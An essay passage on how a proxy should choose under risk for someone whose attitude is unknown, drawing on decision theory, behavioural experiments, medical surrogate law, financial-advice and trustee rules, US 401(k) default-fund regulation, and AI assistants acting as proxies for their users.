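If people deferred to others' attitudes to risk, they would predict what the other person would choose and then choose it. But Polman and Wu's review, quoted in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, found that people's predictions of others' decisions were "relatively unrelated" to the decisions they made for those others. Thoma concludes that people don't follow a strong norm of deference.

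This finding is evidence against the best-guess rule as a description of what people do, but not clearly against the Risk Principle. Under the cautious default, a proxy's predictions and her choices for a stranger should be unrelated. But her choices aren't especially cautious, which doesn't fit that default. The finding also doesn't show that people would ignore a friend who had told them exactly how much risk he would accept. Choosing for such a friend would be a better test of deference, because the proxy would know his attitude instead of predicting it.

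People may instead rely on their own attitude to risk. In *Decision makers use social information to update their preferences*, participants adjusted their own preferences when they received social information, but chose for others as they did for themselves. Doing so is the simplest form of the rule that lets a proxy use any reasonable attitude, and it would explain why so many experiments find no gap between choices for oneself and for others.

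People's predictions of others' risk attitudes are also biased, which matters to a proxy who wants to defer. In three experiments, Hsee and Weber's *A fundamental prediction error* found that participants predicted others would take more risks than they themselves would, over both gains and losses, even when accurate predictions earned them money. The bias disappeared when participants had a vivid rather than an abstract person in mind. Faro and Rottenstreich's *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others’ Preferences Under Risk* found a different error in four studies. Participants expected others to be closer to risk neutrality than those others actually were.

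Both biases lead a proxy to underestimate how cautious a stranger is about gains. Suppose the acquaintance with the injured shoulder has the risk function r(p) = p² and a 60% chance of a spasm. He would choose ice, but if the proxy guesses that he is closer to risk-neutral, with r(p) = p^1.3, she will apply heat. A proxy therefore has a reason to adjust her guesses about strangers towards caution, but only by roughly the size of the usual error. That adjustment won't normally take her to the five-to-one limit. Where people tend to gamble to avoid losses, the two findings support opposite adjustments, since Hsee and Weber's participants expected others to be even bolder than themselves, while Faro and Rottenstreich's expected others to be less bold than they really were.

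People can predict choices quite well when they have good evidence. Chicago Booth's *Why We're So Bad at Making Choices for Others* describes an experiment in which participants saw how six algorithms had chosen in similar situations, then predicted the algorithms' next choices correctly 82% of the time. Participants generally did better with algorithms whose risk tolerance matched their own, so even well-informed predictions can lean towards the predictor's own attitude to risk.

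### What people think a proxy should do

Experiments show what people choose for others, but a rule can be right even if people often break it. Some findings suggest that people do think they should be cautious when choosing for others. Batteux and colleagues mention a study in which people believed they would take less financial risk for others than for themselves, although experiments generally don't find that they do. *Do We Become More Cautious for Others* describes an earlier version of the study by Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga, in which people were no more cautious with large sums when choosing for others than for themselves, but advised others to take less risk in a scenario about jobs.

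Advice may be better evidence of a norm than choices are, because an adviser has to say what she thinks the other person should do. But it may also be worse evidence, because advisers can recommend what sounds prudent without facing the consequences. Either way, these findings support some caution, but they don't show that a proxy should be as cautious as the most cautious reasonable person.

People choosing for others may also follow a norm of risk neutrality. *Deciding for others as a neutral party recruits risk-neutral perspective-taking* suggests that someone who knows little about other people's preferences may find the average outcome the easiest criterion to justify to them. Proxies would then move towards risk neutrality when they don't know the principal's attitude, whereas Buchak tells them to be more cautious in that situation.

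The principals' own wishes are harder to learn from this research, because Batteux and colleagues include only choices in which the person affected has no say. The closest evidence comes from observers. According to Mayiwar, Dorison and Heller (2022) found that people trust decision-makers more, and consider them better leaders, if they respond to whether a choice is described as a gain or a loss. Such decision-makers usually choose the safer option when outcomes are described as gains and the riskier one when they are described as losses. The cautious default forbids this, because it ranks the same outcomes in the same way however they are described.

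But observers judging a leader may not want what a patient whose life is at stake would want. A more direct test would be to describe the shoulder case to people, tell them that a stranger will have to treat them without knowing how they feel about risk, and ask which treatment they would want the stranger to choose. The experimenter could then add the same amount of relief to every outcome, so that neither treatment could leave them worse off than before. If their answers changed, they would be worried about losses. If most still wanted ice, that would support giving worse outcomes extra weight, as Buchak does. To find out how much extra weight, the experimenter could raise the chance of a spasm until they switched to heat.

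## What must doctors, financial advisers and trustees do when a person's attitude is unknown?

Participants in most of the experiments chose for strangers, with small sums at stake, and weren't accountable to anyone. Professionals who take risks for others are bound by laws and codes of conduct, and they can be sued or lose their licence for a bad decision. Medicine, financial advice and trusteeship all have rules for a proxy who doesn't know what the principal would want, but the rules differ considerably.

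### Patients who can't decide

In the United States, doctors and families normally follow a fixed order when deciding for a patient who can't. They start with any advance directive, the instructions the patient wrote while still able to decide. If it doesn't cover the situation, a surrogate, or proxy, tries to make the choice the patient would have made, which *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* calls the substituted judgment standard. If nobody can work out what the patient would have chosen, the surrogate chooses what is in the patient's best interests.

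English law merges the last two steps. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors. Otherwise, whoever decides must act in the patient's best interests, after considering his past and present wishes, the beliefs and values that would have influenced him, and anything else he would have taken into account. *Making Decisions for Other People* (Harvey, Twyman and Harries, 2006) quotes the Act's draft code of practice, under which a person's wishes "will not automatically control the outcome". In 2013 the UK Supreme Court brought the best-interests test closer to substituted judgment by holding that its purpose is to consider matters from the patient's point of view.

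Both systems put a person's known wishes first, as Buchak's Risk Principle does. When nobody knows those wishes, they apply a "best interests" standard, whereas Buchak's principle applies the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. It isn't clear that "best interests" implies any attitude to risk.

Harvey and colleagues describe a patient with two possible treatments. One relieves his worst symptoms with very little risk of death, but some problems will remain and the symptoms may return. The other offers a complete cure with a much higher risk of death. His carer can be fairly sure how he would rank the outcomes, but she mainly doesn't know his attitude to risk. Harvey and colleagues take best interests to include a patient's own risk preferences. That seems right, since he would have taken them into account himself, but it doesn't help a carer who can't find out what they were. The Act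 doesn't specify what attitude she should use instead. Its wording would allow her to be as cautious as Buchak recommends, to go by the average outcome, or to use what Harvey and colleagues call "socially acceptable levels of risk".

The Act does require one kind of caution, which is that decision-makers must consider whether a less restrictive option would do. This protects a patient's freedom but not necessarily his safety. A locked ward makes a confused man less likely to wander into traffic, but it severely restricts him. Harvey and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how much weight to give each side in such conflicts.

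A surrogate who wants to be cautious may not know which treatment is the cautious one. Keeping a patient alive can be the riskier choice, because he may survive in a state he considers worse than death. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients considered incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, or needing care from others to be as bad as death or worse. Suppose a ventilator gives a patient a 30% chance of a good recovery, worth 10, and a 70% chance of severe disability, while death is worth 0. If he values life with the disability at −2, treatment is worth 1.6 to him on average, so a risk-neutral surrogate accepts it. At the five-to-one limit of reasonable caution, treatment is worth −1.5, so a cautious surrogate lets him die. If he instead values life with the disability at 4, every reasonable attitude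 favours treatment. A surrogate can therefore apply the cautious default only after learning how the patient feels about disability.

### How well surrogates predict

Because unconscious patients can't say whether their families chose correctly, researchers give conscious patients hypothetical scenarios, ask which treatments they would want, and have surrogates predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Most of the scenarios concerned treatment to save or prolong the patient's life. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, and those chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of scenarios involving cognitive impairment, median accuracy was 71%, with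 results ranging from 33% to 100%.

Even high figures can be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs answered questions about treatment for a stroke, and the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time. Yet the kappa statistic, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was close to zero in every scenario. Surrogates did well mainly because most patients gave the same answer. In the three scenarios below, someone who ignored the individual patient and always picked the most common choice would have done slightly better than the surrogates:

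| Choice | Surrogates who predicted correctly | Patients who made the most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Operation to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a randomised trial or taking the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

This comparison somewhat supports the rule that a proxy should use a typical person's attitude, but it measures only how often the guess is right. A proxy also has to consider how much each kind of patient stands to lose when she guesses wrong, as the earlier comparison of the median and the average attitude showed.

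Some researchers have proposed algorithms that would predict a patient's wishes from data about many other patients. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 experienced surrogates about these algorithms, and 21 supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided by the patient's best interests. Many thought that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide, and some feared that hospitals would use the predictions to deny people expensive care. In one study that *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites, 78% of surrogates, mostly educated white women in the US, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

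A surrogate can also know her partner's wishes and still choose wrongly for him. Older couples in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should respect each other's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. The researchers suggest that some of the couples' errors came from differences in risk preferences rather than from misjudging what the partner wanted. If so, a brother could know exactly how much his sister fears disability, choose as he would in her place, and make the wrong choice for her because he is more willing to take risks.

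The obvious remedy is to talk about it in advance, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. A 1994 study in the dementia review associated prior discussion with a 29% increase in surrogates' accuracy. Two of the reviews mentioned above differ on how general this is, since the larger one found no significant improvement. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, suggests that talking mainly makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which could leave them more confident but no more accurate. Few of these conversations probably cover risk. If a patient says "I never want to be on a machine", his wife knows which outcome he wants to avoid, but not whether he would accept a 5% chance of it for a good chance of going home.

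Even if families' reports aren't knowledge, a defender of the Risk Principle would be mistaken to apply the cautious default to almost everyone if the harms are like those in the earlier example of 1,000 unconscious patients. There, a similarly strict test denied 560 bold patients a gamble they would have taken. Suppose that proxies also rely on relatives, who can report on 800 of the patients but are right only 68% of the time. About 365 bold patients then miss the gamble, and about 51 cautious ones get it against their wishes. Since a wrong choice harms a bold patient far more than a cautious one in that example, relying on the relatives still does less harm than the strict test.

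Learning what patients want also doesn't guarantee that they get it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a multicentre study in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time.

### The doctor's own attitude

Even patients who can speak usually hear about only the options their doctor thinks are worth offering. Makins cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk, rather than their patients', affected their decisions. *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty*, a study of anaesthetists, reviews further evidence. Risk-averse doctors are more likely to admit patients with acute chest pain, and order more scans for chest and abdominal pain. In one study, risk-seeking doctors admitted fewer of the patients who turned out not to have had a heart attack.

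Clinicians' own attitudes to risk may have only a small effect on their decisions. Smulowitz, Burke and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician Risk Tolerance and Rates of Admission From the Emergency Department*, combined a survey of 691 emergency clinicians in Massachusetts with insurance records of 392,676 visits. They compared the number of patients each clinician admitted with the number expected from the patients' ages, diagnoses and general health. Clinicians who scored higher on a scale of risk tolerance admitted slightly fewer patients than expected, but the correlation was only −0.09, so risk tolerance accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Fear of malpractice suits, stress from uncertainty and dislike of open questions were not significantly associated with admissions.

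Clinicians' admission rates still varied widely, with a quarter admitting fewer than about 36% of their patients and a quarter admitting more than 48%. The same clinician could be quick to admit patients with one condition and slow with another, which suggests that familiarity with a condition matters more than a general attitude to risk. A patient's treatment therefore depends on which doctor he sees, but only a little of that difference seems to come from the doctor's attitude to risk. However, the survey took place in 2020, at least two years after the visits, and a questionnaire may be a poor measure of how someone behaves on a busy shift.

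It can also be hard to say which of a doctor's options is the cautious one. In *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization for patients*, senior psychiatrists who were more comfortable with risk were more likely to recommend admitting patients against their will. If involuntary admission were the safe option, one would expect the opposite. But it deprives patients of their freedom, and a psychiatrist who worries about causing that harm may see discharge as the cautious choice. The surgeon's preventive operation raised the same conflict earlier, between avoiding bad outcomes and avoiding causing harm.

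In a survey by Nebout and colleagues, French general practitioners reported being more cautious for patients than for themselves, which seems to fit Buchak's claim that people are careful with strangers. But they weren't describing what they do when a patient's attitude is unknown. A doctor who is always more cautious for patients will also be too cautious for a bold patient who has told her what he wants.

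### Clients who won't say

Financial advisers have a more explicit duty to find out. Under *2111. Suitability*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, a broker may recommend an investment only if she has a reasonable basis to believe that it suits the customer. She must use "reasonable diligence" to learn his investment profile, which includes his age, finances, goals, experience, need for cash and risk tolerance. The rule no longer covers most advice to ordinary savers, because it excludes recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule for brokers who advise retail customers. That rule has a similar list, which also includes risk tolerance.

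The FINRA rule doesn't tell a broker which risk tolerance to assume if the customer won't answer. She still needs a reasonable basis for the recommendation, so she may be able to recommend something that would suit him whatever his tolerance, but not something that would suit him only if his tolerance is high. European law is stricter. The rules that accompany MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, require an adviser to learn a client's objectives, including his risk tolerance, and his financial situation, including his ability to bear losses. If she doesn't obtain this information, she must not recommend anything. The UK kept this requirement after leaving the EU.

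The European rules distinguish a client's willingness to take risk from his capacity to bear loss, although people often use "risk tolerance" for both. Willingness is his attitude to risk, which is the risk function in the terms used so far. Capacity depends on how a loss would affect his life, so it affects the utilities of the outcomes.

Suppose that two clients, Priya and Tom, each have £100,000. In three years, a savings account will be worth £102,000 and a fund is equally likely to be worth £130,000 or £85,000. Priya has no particular need for the money. Tom needs £95,000 to pay off his mortgage and will otherwise lose his home, which would be as bad for him as losing another £60,000. Counting £1,000 as one unit, the account is worth 102 to both of them, and the value of the fund depends on their attitudes:

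| Attitude | Fund for Priya | Fund for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 116.8 | 99.2 |
| Risk-neutral | 107.5 | 77.5 |
| r(p) = p² | 96.3 | 51.3 |
| Five-to-one limit | 92.5 | 42.5 |

An adviser who knows Tom's finances doesn't need to ask how he feels about risk, because he should choose the account whichever of these attitudes he has. A low capacity for loss can therefore settle the choice without a cautious default. The adviser does have to ask Priya, because a client with a high capacity for loss may still hate risk.

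Advisers often use questionnaires to measure clients' willingness to take risks, but the answers may affect the advice less than they should. In *Retail Financial Advice* (2017), a study of Canadian households, Stephen Foerster, Juhani Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the identity of a client's adviser explained considerably more of the risk in the client's portfolio than the client's own characteristics did, including age, investment horizon and stated risk tolerance. How advisers allocated their own money strongly predicted how they allocated their clients' money. The adviser's influence remained after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between clients, which suggests that it was not just a result of bold clients choosing bold advisers.

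As laboratory studies sometimes find, people here seem to be choosing for others as they would for themselves. This is more troubling when advisers have asked clients about their attitudes to risk, because the clients then have reason to think their answers will determine their portfolios. A friend who picks a treatment for an unconscious man has promised him nothing. The evidence from Canada suggests that requiring advisers to collect this information isn't enough to make them defer to it. A regulator who wanted them to defer would also have to check whether cautious and bold clients actually get different portfolios.

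### From safe assets to a safe portfolio

A trustee looks after money for beneficiaries who may be children, or not yet born, and so can't always ask them how much risk they would accept. Since a Massachusetts decision of 1830, American courts have required trustees to invest as a prudent person would. Courts and legislatures often applied this standard to each investment separately. Some states published lists of approved assets, mostly bonds and mortgages, and a trustee who bought anything else could be liable for any loss on it, even if the trust as a whole had done well.

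This kind of caution can leave beneficiaries worse off without making them any safer. Suppose that one investment gains 12 in a boom and loses 4 in a slump, that another does the opposite, and that the two states are equally likely. A trustee at the five-to-one limit values each one at −1.3 and rejects both in favour of a bond that earns a certain 2. But splitting the money equally between the two investments would earn 4 in either state, so even under maximin she should hold them instead of the bond. Real investments offset each other much less neatly, but most portfolios can gain something from diversification.

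The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model law that almost every state has since adopted in some form, requires courts to judge each investment by its part in the whole portfolio. It rules out no type of asset. The portfolio's risk and return objectives must suit the trust's purpose and the beneficiaries' circumstances. A trust that pays for a disabled child's care should take less risk than one that will pass to rich grandchildren in forty years.

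Federal pension law had already taken this route, as the Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) recounts. ERISA, the 1974 law that governs most private pensions in the US, requires people who run pension plans to act as a prudent person familiar with such matters would. In 1979 the department explained that they satisfy this duty if they properly consider the facts, including an investment's role in the portfolio, and act accordingly. In 1981 it said the law gave them more flexibility than many states' trust law had. They must compare an investment's possible losses and gains with those of alternatives that carry similar risks.

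That comparison is useful for choosing between two funds of similar risk, but it doesn't determine how much risk to take. A cautious portfolio and a bold one can both be prudent, as long as neither passes up a chance to earn more for the same risk. Courts also leave this choice largely to the person who runs the plan. They look at how she reached her decision and what she knew at the time, not at how the investment turned out. In 1990, one court said the duty "requires prudence, not prescience". So a trustee who has investigated carefully may choose from a range of attitudes to risk, much like a proxy who may use any reasonable attitude she likes.

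The courts agree with Buchak that a proxy can defend a bad result by pointing to how things might have gone. But they don't share her view that the defence must be stronger when the person ends up badly off, because a court that looks only at the process requires the same diligence whatever the result.

### Savers who never choose

Regulators had to decide how cautious a default should be when employers began enrolling workers automatically in 401(k) plans, the most common kind of workplace retirement account in the US. Workers can choose their own investments, but many never do, so the plan has to choose for them. Employers often used money market or stable value funds, which preserve what the saver has paid in and earn modest interest. In 2006 Congress offered employers legal protection for default investments that met the Department of Labor's standards. Under the department's *Default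 Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007), a fund that only preserves capital meets those standards for just the first 120 days after a worker's first contribution.

After that, the employer can move the money to one of three kinds of default:

- a fund that shifts from shares towards bonds as the worker ages (a target-date fund);
- a fund with a fixed mix that suits the plan's members as a group;
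- an account in which a manager adjusts the mix to the worker's age.

The employer must tell workers about the default in advance and every year, and workers can move their money elsewhere. The department allowed the 120 days because workers are most likely to leave the plan during that time, and the employer can then return their contributions without a loss.

The department excluded capital preservation as a long-term default mainly because it expected such funds to earn too little, making savers more likely to reach retirement without enough money. It also worried that savers would take inclusion in the rule as a sign that the government considered the funds suitable for retirement. Its other reason, which bears directly on the argument about complaints, was that employers might prefer a capital-preservation fund because it rarely shows a loss in dollars and they thought it less likely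 to get them sued.

Employers seem to have expected complaints only about too much risk, the kind Buchak accepts. The department saw this as a problem to correct, since a proxy who protects herself from complaints about losses can impoverish people who would never think of suing over missed gains. If the complaints people make are a poor guide to how well a proxy has served them, they are also weak evidence for a cautious default.

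But the rule doesn't show that regulators rejected Buchak's default, because the cautious choice depends on the period over which a proxy judges the risk. Suppose that after inflation a mixed fund is equally likely to gain 16% or lose 6% each year, whatever happened the year before, while a safe fund gains 1% for certain. Over a single year, a proxy at the five-to-one limit values the mixed fund at a loss of 2.3% and chooses the safe one. If she judges only the final balance, and each extra dollar is worth the same to the saver, she switches to the mixed fund when he won't need the money for five years or more:

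| Years until the saver needs the money | $1 in the safe fund | $1 in the mixed fund, valued at the five-to-one limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.01 | $0.98 |
| 4 | $1.04 | $1.04 (slightly less) |
| 5 | $1.05 | $1.06 |
| 30 | $1.35 | $2.63 |

After 30 years, the mixed fund does worse than the safe one only about 5% of the time. On these invented figures, even the most cautious reasonable proxy would choose the mixed fund for a young worker. Applying the default to each year separately would be a mistake, as it was for the household warranties. Several bad years in a row are more likely in real markets than the example assumes, which would lengthen the period before she switched. Her reasoning would still support a fund that becomes safer as the worker approaches retirement, as target-date funds do.

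The department also estimated who would gain and lose, though it counted the effects of automatic enrolment together with those of the investment rule. In its low estimate, 1.6 million people aged 65 or over would have $1.3 billion more pension income in 2034, an average gain of about $810 each, and 0.6 million would have $0.3 billion less, an average loss of $500 each. A proxy at the five-to-one limit who acted for one of these 2.2 million people, without knowing which, would value the change at about $75 a year and so would narrowly accept it.

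That result is fragile. It leaves out differences within each group, and some people would lose far more than $500. It also leaves out savers whom the change wouldn't affect. If there were 2.2 million of them, including them would lower the chance of a gain from 73% to 36%, and the same proxy would value the change at a loss of about $100 a year, even though the average effect per person would still be positive. A regulator who applied the cautious default literally would therefore have to decide exactly which group the unknown saver belongs to, and that choice could change the policy.

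Many firms objected to the rule during the consultation. Some argued that stable value funds earn nearly as much as corporate bonds, so the department had overstated the advantage of shares. Others warned that workers who saw their balances fall would stop saving, which would leave them worse off than a stable value fund would have. If the second argument is right, a cautious default may be better for some savers because of how they would react to a loss, whatever their attitude to risk in theory.

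The department also limited how much risk a default could take. One commenter asked whether a default could hold only shares, which might suit young workers. The department thought this might be appropriate for people who chose it themselves, but it insisted that a default include some protection for capital. Savers may therefore take more risk for themselves than an employer can take for them while keeping its legal protection. This is a moderate version of the intuition behind the Risk Principle. Within these limits, an employer can use any of the approved defaults without comparing them, and nobody has to consider an individual saver's risk tolerance. When choosing a fund for the whole group, an employer must consider only the workers' age, because the plan may have no other information about them.

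The rule protects employers from liability but doesn't forbid other defaults. An employer can still use a stable value fund if she judges it prudent for her workers, but without the automatic protection. The implementing regulation, *Fiduciary relief for investments in qualified default investment alternatives* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), treats a saver who makes no choice "as exercising control over the assets in his or her account". This legal fiction determines who bears the loss, but it doesn't show that the saver accepted the risk, since he may never have opened the notice.

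The 2007 rule was still in force in August 2026, according to *Rules and Regulations for Fiduciary Responsibility* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. But the default funds may soon hold different investments. In March 2026 the department proposed legal protection for employers who follow a set process when adding investments such as private equity to their plans. It sent a final version to the White House on 5 November 2026, and *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026) reported four days later that the text was still unpublished. Officials expect savers to acquire these assets mostly through target-date funds, according to Money Talks News' *Trump's Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity* (2026), so many of the people affected would be savers who never chose a fund.

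The same article reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no consensus on whether private equity does better than public shares after accounting for risk and fees. A proxy who adopts Stefánsson's version of the cautious default, which also means avoiding unclear odds, would have a reason to keep private equity out of a default fund even if her best estimate of its returns were favourable.

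Another proposal from the department would weaken deference. Since 2022, employers have been able to consider workers' preferences when choosing which prudent funds to offer. The National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules* explains that the department wants to remove this provision and require decisions to rest on workers' financial interests. The proposal mainly concerns environmental and social goals, but a worker's dislike of risk is also a preference. The term "financial interests" doesn't specify an attitude to risk, so someone would have to supply one.

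### Comparing the rules with the Risk Principle

All of these fields tell a proxy to learn something about the principal first, and none of them requires her to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude if she fails:

| Proxy | How she finds out | If the attitude is still unknown | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate or doctor | Reads any directive, asks people close to the patient | Acts in his best interests | Whatever attitude she brings to "best interests" |
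| US broker | Uses reasonable diligence | Recommends only what she can justify without it | Safe for every plausible attitude, or decline |
| EU or UK adviser | Must obtain the information | Recommends nothing | Decline to act |
| Trustee | Looks at the trust's purpose and beneficiaries | Chooses a suitable mix | Any reasonable attitude |
| Employer with a default fund | Gives notice and lets the worker choose | Uses a mixed fund, often based on age | A typical person's needs, within limits |

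An adviser can decline to advise because her client can carry on without her. An emergency doctor can't decline to act, and neither can a pension plan that has already taken a worker's money. But an adviser who declines can leave her client with much the same result as the cautious default, as when Priya refuses to fill in the questionnaire and her money stays in the savings account. The Department of Labor worried about this result for workers who never choose. The adviser's rule is easier to defend, because Priya can end the caution at any time by answering a few questions.

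That may also be a reason to accept less caution for the worker than for the unconscious patient. The worker gets a notice every year, can change funds, and has decades for good years to make up for bad ones, while the patient gets no notice and may face the risk only once. If a cautious default is right anywhere in these professions, it is most likely to be right for the patient, but medicine's rules give the least guidance on how much risk to take when nobody knows what the patient would have accepted.

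## Which attitude to risk should an AI assistant take for its user?

An AI assistant that can buy tickets or move money is a proxy for its user, and it often knows less about her than a relative or a financial adviser would. Suppose a user asks the assistant to book a trip and then goes offline. A fixed ticket costs $100, but there is a 20% chance that her plans will change and she will have to pay another $100. A flexible ticket costs $130 whatever happens.

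The fixed ticket costs $120 on average, so a risk-neutral assistant buys it. At the five-to-one limit of reasonable caution, the 80% chance of avoiding the second payment has a weight of only 0.56. The fixed ticket then counts as costing about $144, so an assistant that follows the cautious default buys the flexible one.

| User's attitude | Fixed ticket counts as costing | Choice | Cost to her of getting the other ticket |
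|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | $111 | Fixed | $19 |
| Risk-neutral | $120 | Fixed | $10 |
| Mildly averse, r(p) = p^1.3 | $125 | Fixed | $5 |
| r(p) = p² | $136 | Flexible | $6 |
| Five-to-one, r(p) = p^2.585 | $144 | Flexible | $14 |

Over 1,000 such bookings, users of the cautious assistant pay about $10,000 more. It is doubtful that so much caution is reasonable at these stakes. A person at the five-to-one limit would pay up to $44 to avoid a 20% chance of losing $100. That makes sense if a second payment would leave her unable to pay the rent, but then her finances explain the choice, whatever her attitude to risk. A user who would hardly notice losing $100 has no such reason, and she will probably travel again. As with the household warranties, the assistant should apply the cautious default to her bookings as a whole, and the default favours the fixed ticket over nine or more independent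 bookings. The default makes more difference to choices she faces once, such as what to do with her savings.

### When the assistant should ask

If the user is online, the assistant can ask about her attitude to risk, but the question is worth her time only if the flexible ticket costs between about $111 and $144. Outside that range, her answer wouldn't change the choice. At $105, even the boldest user in the table would want the ticket, and at $150, even the most cautious would refuse it.

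Suppose that 80% of users are risk-neutral and 20% are at the five-to-one limit. If the assistant would otherwise buy everybody the $130 flexible ticket, asking saves users $8 each on average. If it would otherwise weight the two attitudes by how common they are, it would buy everybody the fixed ticket, and asking saves about $2.80 each. Most people would answer a one-line question to save that much. If every price were a hundred times smaller, asking would save 8 cents at most, and the question would be a nuisance.

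An assistant could ask once how a user feels about small risks, apply the answer to all of them, and ask separately about large or irreversible purchases. European financial advisers must find out a client's risk tolerance before recommending anything, but that rule would be too strict for buying tickets, because the user is also worse off if the last seat sells while she is offline.

### Whom the assistant stands for

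Each user faces one gamble, while the company that runs the assistant sees the combined result of many. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma calls the question of whom such a system represents the "moral proxy problem". Artificial agents aren't yet responsible for their own choices, so she treats them as choosing on behalf of humans. These could be individual users or people who control many agents at once, such as designers and regulators.

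In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it is certain to save one person, or to another where it has an equal chance of saving three people or nobody. Thoma thinks a human coordinator could choose to save the one without being irrational or immoral. But the centre's designer might be settling 100 such choices in advance. Always going to the second accident would save 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 the safe policy would save. The safe policy then seems unreasonably cautious.

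An agent that represents its user should be able to adopt the user's attitude to risk, while one that represents designers or regulators should be risk-neutral. Thoma points out that designers usually build agents to achieve the best average score on some measure, which makes the agents risk-neutral and tacitly favours designers and regulators. To serve users, designers could let them choose the agent's attitude to risk or have the agent copy the choices that people typically make. When designers know nothing about the user's attitude, Thoma is attracted to Buchak's rule of using the most risk-averse reasonable attitude.

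She argues that either answer has drawbacks. Reasonable people disagree about risk, which is a reason for companies and governments to leave such choices to individuals. Users may also feel responsible for what their agents do. But if a designer follows cautious users' attitudes, the total result is almost certain to be worse than if the agents were risk-neutral. The designer of a risk-neutral agent, however, can't claim that everyone gains if all the agents behave the same way, because a cautious user's own prospects don't improve when other people's agents take risks.

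The conflict is small for everyday purchases. Thoma notes that users who often face similar risks, as frequent travellers do, may have a reason to be neutral about them anyway. The conflict is greatest for rare, serious choices such as medical ones.

If only money is at stake, the company can also take on the risk itself, which a rescue centre can't do when lives are at stake. It could buy fixed tickets, charge each user $125 and pay for any changes. Cautious users would get certainty for less than the flexible ticket costs. Over 1,000 independent bookings, the company would lose money only if more than 250 users changed their plans, which almost never happens when the average is 200.

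Thoma's other main example concerns risks to strangers. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a stumbling pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Its passenger is safe either way. Over 100,000 such choices, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes 200. Many drivers might still stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But under the Risk Principle, a proxy should follow the principal's attitude to risks the principal will bear. The principle gives an owner no authority to decide how much risk his car should impose on pedestrians, so the case for letting users set the attitude is weaker for the car than for the ticket.

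### A representative or a product

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), a report partly funded by OpenAI, describes two models of an assistant's relationship with its user. On the proxy model, the assistant represents the user and should copy her attitude to risk. On the off-the-shelf tool model, the assistant is a product for achieving good outcomes, and the developer sets its attitude to risk or limits it to a certain range. Human agents differ in a similar way. Professional bodies regulate how lawyers act for their clients, while personal assistants mostly agree terms with their employers.

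Under the proxy model, the assistant has no attitude to copy from a new user yet, so it needs a default until it learns more. Under the tool model, the developer has already chosen the attitude, and a user can choose the tool. If a company offered one booking tool that favored low prices and another that favored caution, a user who picked the first would be accepting some risk in advance. This is weaker than consent to a particular ticket, but the company would learn more about the user's attitude to risk than if it offered no choice. This works only if the company labels the tools clearly and offers enough variety.

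An unusually cautious or bold user might not find a model that suits her without adjusting it, because today's models may not vary much in their attitudes to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone in wind, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing. Participants first rated how risky a situation was and then chose how boldly to act, so the researchers could compare their actions at the same level of perceived risk. Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. As a group, the models covered a narrower range of attitudes than the people did.

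Developers also have their own interests and duties. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that an assistant may be reckless only because it matches a reckless user, and that a reckless assistant can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical mistake by an AI agent that several parties could have prevented. The developer, for example, could have made the system more reliable and better at following the user's goals.

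Liability gives developers a reason to make assistants cautious even for users who don't benefit. A user who has to pay a second $100 will notice and may complain, while one who pays $30 for flexibility she never uses probably won't. The US Department of Labor worried about a similar pattern when employers chose very safe default funds for their workers' pensions. A company that earned commission on tickets would have another reason to prefer the more expensive ticket.

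Thoma thinks the moral proxy problem makes it harder to divide responsibility between users and developers. If cars that follow their owners' cautious attitudes cause more deaths in total, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the total. If risk-neutral rescue systems often save nobody when they could have saved somebody, it seems unfair to blame users who would never have taken that gamble. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an assistant makes bookings. A developer who lets users choose a risk setting can reasonably expect them to accept the results, but one who chooses for them is responsible for the results.

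### Learning a user's attitude

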